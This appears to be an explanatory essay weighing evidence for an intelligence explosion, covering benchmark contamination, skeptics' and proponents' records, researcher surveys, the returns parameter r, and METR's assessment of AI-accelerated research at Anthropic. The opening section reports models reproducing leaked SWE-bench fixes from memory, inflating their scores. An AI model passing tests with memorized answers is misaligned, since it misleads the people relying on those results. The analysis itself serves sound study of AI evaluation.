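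Leaked answers raise test scores. OpenAI suspected a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked nearly impossible. One of them required a setting that wasn't in the instructions, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release history. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 was given the correct repair for each problem and had 15 turns to draw details out of the model. A second model judged how much new information came out, and another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

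All three models had at least some of the problems in their training data. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. OpenAI didn't estimate how much the leaks raised scores, so the audit doesn't show how much of the increase reflected real improvement.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but after a later audit estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken too.

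Contamination doesn't affect every result equally. Zhang and colleagues' self-improving agent raised its score on SWE-bench problems from 20 to 50 percent while using the same language model throughout. Any answers the model had memorized were available to it from the start, so leaked answers are a poor explanation for the gain.

A test with no leaks can still measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. He finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to a selection effect, because researchers build tests from tasks that a computer can grade, and such tasks are tidier than most work.

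### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a passed test should change a skeptic's mind. The odds on the objection after a pass are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(pass if the objection is true) / P(pass if the objection is false)

Suppose a skeptic thinks an objection is 80 percent likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a machine has a 10 percent chance of passing the test if the objection is true and a 50 percent chance if it is false. After a pass, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.5, or 0.8 to 1, so the skeptic should now think the objection is slightly more likely to be false than true.

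If a possible leak of the answers raises the first chance from 0.1 to 0.3, the odds after a pass are 4 × 0.3/0.5, or 2.4 to 1.

| Test | Chance of a pass if the objection is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | Odds after a pass | Probability of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| Possibly leaked | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| Worthless | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

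A poor proxy has the same effect as a leak, because it also lets a machine pass when the objection is true. But passing a suspect test is still some evidence against the objection, and passing several is stronger evidence. Five passes on possibly leaked tests would lower the odds in favor of the objection from 4 to 1 to about 0.3 to 1 if the tests' faults were unrelated. The faults are often related, though, because one careless collection of training data can leak many tests at once.

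New discoveries are the best evidence, because there is no published answer that could have leaked into the training data. Examples include AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices and the proof of Erdős problem 728, though someone still has to check that each result wasn't already published in an obscure paper.

### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AI often complain that skeptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* begins with a friend of the writer who believes most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike or even superhuman.

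Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the complaint formally in Nature, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes their three levels of evidence as adequate conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. They argue that the best models have reached the first two levels and that people don't need the third to count as intelligent. In extracts in *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), they charge that critics who retreat to a new hypothesis after each success show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism."

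In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in turn accuse enthusiasts of redefining artificial general intelligence (AGI), from flexible competence in unfamiliar situations to high scores or economic usefulness. They have a point. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

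They also argue that different processes can produce similar behavior. In one comparison, language models rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but gave confident ratings where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. This is a useful warning because a different process may cause failures in other situations. But their stronger claim, that similar behavior is no evidence of a similar process, goes too far, because the more varied the situations in which a machine behaves sensibly, the fewer shortcuts can explain its behavior.

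*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question itself and objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing, but little in the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the label.

Bayes' rule helps distinguish evasion from correction. If the machine in the example had failed the sound test, the skeptic's odds would have risen to 4 × 0.9/0.5, or 7.2 to 1. A skeptic who would have counted that failure as support has to become less confident after a pass, and explaining the pass away instead is evasion.

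The clearest sign that a critic is correcting a mistaken proxy is that the criticism came before machines did well on the test. Hofstadter and Hovy said in 2011 that clever tricks would defeat the Winograd schemas, years before any machine did well on them. A later criticism can still be right, but it should identify a fault that others can check, as OpenAI did with its 138 coding problems. It should also come with a new test that the critic would accept. LeCun's claim that no text could teach a model what happens to an object on a pushed table was at least specific enough that it could be proved wrong.

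Agreeing on terms in advance helps, though people still argue about the result. In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new model, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows it failing at a trivial task and concludes that the task requires true intelligence. A reader called Vitor thought making image generators draw exactly what people asked for was AI-complete, and in 2022 Alexander and Vitor bet on five prompts, with a deadline of June 2025. Alexander declared victory within months, then withdrew the claim after readers objected to the pictures. He declared victory again in 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes.

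### Who changed their minds

Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year of calling GPT-3 clueless. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he had always thought machines that rival people were too far off to worry about, and that losing this belief was traumatic. He was especially surprised because a language model passes information forward through its layers to produce each word, without the internal loops he thought a mind needed. Even so, he complained in The Atlantic that July that GPT-4 wrote a poor imitation of his prose.

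Hinton had never doubted neural networks, but he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, he told the New York Times in May 2023. He now thought they might be 5 to 20 years away. His main reason was that identical copies of a digital model can learn from different data and pool what they learn by sharing changes to their weights, which brains can't do. Models also seemed to store much more knowledge than a person in far fewer connections, so their learning method might be better than the brain's. Mint's *Future of AI*, from May 2026, lists him among those who expect AGI within a couple of years.

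When o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles in December 2024, he called it a real advance, and in 2025 he said he had shortened his estimate for human-level AI from about ten years to five. He said that models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them, which earlier ones could not do. He later released harder tests, but he revised his position fairly, since he lowered his confidence as well as replacing the test.

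Other critics have kept their objections. Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that language models are "deeply flawed imitators" and that the gains from making them larger had begun to shrink. Bender restated her view in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Test scores could not easily change her mind, because her central claim is about meaning, not performance. Chomsky published his essay in March 2023 and had a severe stroke that June that affected his speech, so the essay can't be taken as his view of later models.

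### Marcus's bets

Marcus has tried harder than most skeptics to make his views testable. In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, and he didn't take it up. In April 2024 Musk predicted an AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, as Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. On August 31, 2026, Musk predicted superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million and again got no reply.

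Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
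- **The most proficient people:** write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks he has at least a 91 percent chance of winning. The two men allow modest adaptation of the systems to each task, which they define as about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges will decide who wins.

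In January 2025, 54 Metaculus users gave Gary Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning his bet with Miles Brundage (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) counted "approximately zero" of the bet's tasks solved as of September 2. He is a party to the bet, and his count looks harsh given how quickly recent models have learned unfamiliar games.

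The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has since reported, in *AI #196* (November 2026), that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He says Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result stands, it bears on both the discovery task and the proof task, though the bet requires discoveries to be made with little or no human involvement. The same newsletter calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, and the book and the screenplay could be those two.

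Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They didn't say that fewer successes would show its absence, and most people couldn't do four of the tasks. So a win for Marcus would be much stronger evidence against Musk's forecasts than against the equivalence premise, which requires only the intelligence of an average human. Marcus also has a bet with Nathan Young about Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. Metaculus (2025) expects that bet to be settled in March 2027.

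### The proponents' record

Proponents have been wrong too. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, judged each disagreement in the two men's debate by whose readers would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc and, by a smaller margin, on his expectation that AI would arrive before brain emulations. It favored Hanson on three questions: whether AI systems could easily share what they had learned, whether improvements in one project would help others, and how much computing power mattered. Overall, it put Hanson slightly ahead.

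Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had guessed that a mind as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Some commenters defended him by arguing that language models also needed better algorithms. According to another, algorithms became 44 times as efficient by one measure between 2012 and 2020 (about 5 doublings), while the computation used in the largest training runs grew more than 10,000-fold (about 13 doublings). Other commenters disputed the figure of 44 or cited estimates that put the two gains much closer together.

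The verdict on sharing is less certain. The post pointed out that people can merge some networks by averaging their weights. Commenters replied that this works only when the networks have the same starting point and early training, and that developers usually train new language models from scratch. Others answered that hobbyists pass on GPT-4's abilities by training small models on its output.

The post named no winner on two further questions because the predictions were too vague. AlphaGo Zero used no human knowledge and GPT-4 depended on it, so each man can point to a success. Yudkowsky later said that on Hanson's view nothing like GPT-3 should exist, and recalled having argued that people design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The post's writer searched the debate for "car" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument. One commenter thought Hanson's praise of Cyc showed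 that he did expect each skill to need its own engineering. Because readers of the full debate disagree about what Hanson predicted, later events can't show whether his prediction came true.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing whom to quote. AI Impacts has asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast put a 50 percent chance of this at 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, which ended before ChatGPT came out. In the October 2023 survey, the date was 2047. A shift of 13 years in a little over a year suggests that the new models surprised researchers.

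The 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses, the most of any survey of its kind. But only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more willing to do so. The researchers invited people who had published in six leading venues, who know a great deal about building AI but have no proven skill at forecasting it.

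The wording of the question mattered even more. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task. Those researchers forecast a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, even though an occupation is only a collection of tasks and the dates should be close.

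## Does progress toward human-level AI answer objections to self-improvement beyond it?

The researchers in these surveys forecast when machines will match human workers. An intelligence explosion also requires those machines to build much better ones, which someone can doubt even if they are certain that machines will match humans. In Chalmers's scheme, most of what deep learning has achieved supports the equivalence premise. The extension and amplification premises are conditional, and they don't become more probable just because their conditions do.

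A skeptic in 2011 might have given equivalence a 50 percent chance, extension an 80 percent chance given equivalence, and amplification a 30 percent chance given both. The skeptic's probability of an explosion would then have been 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 12 percent. Deep learning might raise the first number to 95 percent, and the probability of an explosion to about 23 percent. Without new evidence about the later steps, even certainty about equivalence would raise that probability only to 24 percent.

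### Gains that shrink, hold or grow

Amplification depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence. Chalmers thought an opponent's best hope was to attack this thesis. He suggested, for example, that beyond a certain point a 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on.

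In that series every machine is more intelligent than its designer and the loop never stops, yet hardly anything happens. The table compares it with two others, starting from an intelligence of 100:

| Gain per generation | After 1 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 110 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| Stays at 10% | 110 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| Grows by a tenth each time (10%, 11%, 12.1%...) | 110 | 178 | 436 | About 13,400 |

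Chalmers suggested 100 times human intelligence as a possible threshold for superintelligence. Constant gains reach it in 49 generations and growing gains in 20, but halving gains level off about 21 percent above the starting level. All three series begin with a 10 percent gain, so one successful round of self-improvement can't show which of them a real system is following.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected gains to grow if anything. His example was that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. But Turing worked when the easy ideas in computing had not yet been found, so the example shows only that a little more ability can matter a lot at one moment, not that it would keep doing so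 generation after generation, as the thesis requires. Even if returns did diminish, Chalmers argued, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

He also pointed out that the argument depends on the scale. Constant 10 percent gains look explosive in the table, but on a logarithmic scale they are equal steps. And an ability that amplifies itself may not improve other abilities. Programming ability could explode while the ability to run a clinical trial improves only slightly.

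### Where success so far does help

Progress toward human-level AI supports the later premises in two ways. First, Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, and since 2012 developers have repeatedly improved it with larger networks, more data and better algorithms. If the same method reaches human level, it would be odd for the improvements to stop exactly there.

But a method that can be extended can still have steep diminishing returns. In the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, halving the part of a model's loss that comes from its finite size takes about 8 times as many parameters, and halving the part that comes from finite data takes about 12 times as much text. Doing both takes roughly 90 times as much computation. The formula is for a fixed algorithm, however, and an AI doing AI research would spend much of its time looking for a better one.

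The second link is Chalmers's point that the loop doesn't have to start at human level. AI systems that are worse than people at many things now help build their successors, as AlphaEvolve did by speeding up Gemini's training. Anyone who watches only for full automation of AI research may therefore notice the acceleration late. In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

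However, AI can help with AI research without starting a feedback loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use, like the move from paper to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but it doesn't then produce a better spreadsheet that makes the accountant faster still.

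### Objections that begin after human level

A skeptic can accept every success described so far and still reject an intelligence explosion. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford, granted for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that machines may approach human intelligence. He attacked only the claim that their intelligence would then grow explosively for a long time. He thought this extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, and he warned against assuming that rapid growth will continue. For example, a well-known model from 1960 fitted the rapid growth of the world's population and implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

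Thorstad's main argument is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. He accepted that machines would cope better than people with the growing body of knowledge, but the easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. A small decline in research productivity in each round would also compound over the many rounds that an explosion requires.

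A separate objection is that computing power could be a bottleneck. If a million AIs doing research share the computers that a thousand people used to share, each can run only a thousandth as many experiments, so they may spend most of their time waiting. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* answers that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so the same chips can run more and more of them. This helps only if small experiments are informative about large models, and sometimes they aren't.

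Chollet had made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that, besides a brain, intelligence depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilization, which supplies language, books and tools. A better brain in the same surroundings, he thought, would soon be limited by them. He added that science already improves itself, since its discoveries help scientists make more, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace despite enormous growth in effort.

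Millions of copies of a model that read each other's results and build each other's tools would be more like a society than a single brain, so the objection is somewhat weaker against them. But they would still depend on their surroundings for chips, electricity and experimental results. This version of Chollet's claim is close to Thorstad's point about bottlenecks.

### How fast returns must diminish to stop the loop

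Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that returns to research diminish. They disagree about how quickly, which economists describe with a parameter called r. Applied to AI, r is the number of times that software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. If A is the efficiency of the software and R is the total effort so far, then, in suitable units:

A = R^r

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per month grows in step with A. It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the doublings get faster and faster, and if it is below 1 they get slower. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

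| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | About 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 17 months | About 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 10 months | About 6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 6 months | About 3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, though nobody knows how that would translate into intelligence. No real system could keep up any of these rates forever, because software efficiency has a limit.

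The definition lets us check what Thorstad's examples prove. One of them is Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, chip companies kept this up only by increasing their research effort about 18-fold, so ideas were certainly getting harder to find. But capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about 4 times. That makes r about 5, far above the level needed for an explosion. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an accelerating loop, and an opponent has to show that returns diminish fast enough to prevent one.

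Estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with a lot of uncertainty. Nobody has measured r for research done by machines alone, because no such research program exists.

### METR at Anthropic

The best evidence on the self-improvement loop comes from one company. Anthropic invited METR to find out how much AI was accelerating its research, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The investigators worked from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

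METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judged that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

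Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Infobae gives two more reasons METR might have overestimated the change: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The case for a lasting acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in an earlier document about a released model, and the newer models raised this to 1.9. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that people who saw only public models could reasonably think there had been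 a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They make it less likely, but three models trained within a few months of each other are limited evidence of a trend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9, so AI would be making research go about 1.6 times as fast. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so readers can't check it.

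In informal polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company equally. If 40 percent of the work of improving a model went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole would go only about 1.6 times as fast. Both figures could therefore be right, which would mean that bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described are already limiting the loop, but the employees could equally have been exaggerating.

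People were still in charge of the research. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR also found no bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more details.

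METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models.

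The two organizations had disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic said in August that they had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main report, called it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks of METR's report, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On November 9, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, in documents for its stock market listing, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*,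 quotes Anthropic as saying it based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

METR's findings are good evidence for Chalmers's suggestion that a system below human level overall can speed up the design of its successors. They are much weaker evidence for amplification, because a pace that doubles once and then stays constant isn't an explosion. At 1.9 times the old pace, three years would bring a little under six years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again in both the second and third years, the same period would bring more than 13 years' worth. METR's report covers only one year, and Chalmers's warning about scales applies to it too, since "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on one particular index.

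### Is the loop strong enough?

In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors argued in September that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They note that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Copies of an AI system could add the equivalent of millions more, and the effective workforce would grow again as these copies built better successors. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this growth could outweigh diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. In terms of the simple model above, they think r could be above 1 once machines do the research.

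They wrote before METR's report. Their evidence included claims from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said that by August AI systems were doing 26 percent of its AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI said its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies were measuring themselves, and their claims describe how much work AI does, not how much that work speeds up progress.

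Feedback can also come from outside software. The economics paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models several fields of research that make one another more productive, as when better chips improve AI and better AI helps design chips. It also includes a financial loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Either could help offset diminishing returns, so an r slightly below 1 for software alone wouldn't rule out explosive growth. The financial loop would be much slower than a purely digital one, though, because companies need time to earn money and build factories.

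Naam doubts that the present loop is anywhere near strong enough. In September he estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. One way to see how a loop can fall that far short is to drop the assumption that AI does all the research. Let e be the percentage by which research effort grows when software gets 1 percent better. In the simple model, improvement accelerates without limit only if

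r × e > 1

When research is fully automated and the chips are fixed, e is 1 and only r matters. While people still do most of the important work, e may be small. If r is 1 and a 10 percent improvement in software adds only 1 or 2 percent to research effort, the product of e and r is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold of 1. These figures are an illustration, not Naam's calculation. Chips had an r of about 5 for decades without an explosion, because better chips contributed little to the research that led to the next ones.

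The condition shows how Naam and the September paper could both be right. Naam judged the loop as it stood, with e held down by human involvement, while the paper examines what would happen if automation removed the humans. Both were written without METR's data on unreleased models, which makes AI's current contribution look larger than public models suggested but doesn't supply e. Estimating e requires knowing how the speed-up changes as the models improve, and the only published evidence of such a change is weak and comes from the employee polls.

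In a July note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham separated the question of how AI may accelerate AI research from the question of whether the feedback could make that acceleration sustain itself. The note discusses a paper that models both. METR's later report answers the first question fairly well for one company. A skeptic can accept the whole report and still deny that the acceleration could sustain itself.

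*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with researchers at universities and frontier AI companies. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers could see unreleased models and internal results that the academics couldn't, which is a reason to take their view seriously. But they also had careers, and often shares, that depended on rapid progress, and the academics had no way to check that internal evidence.
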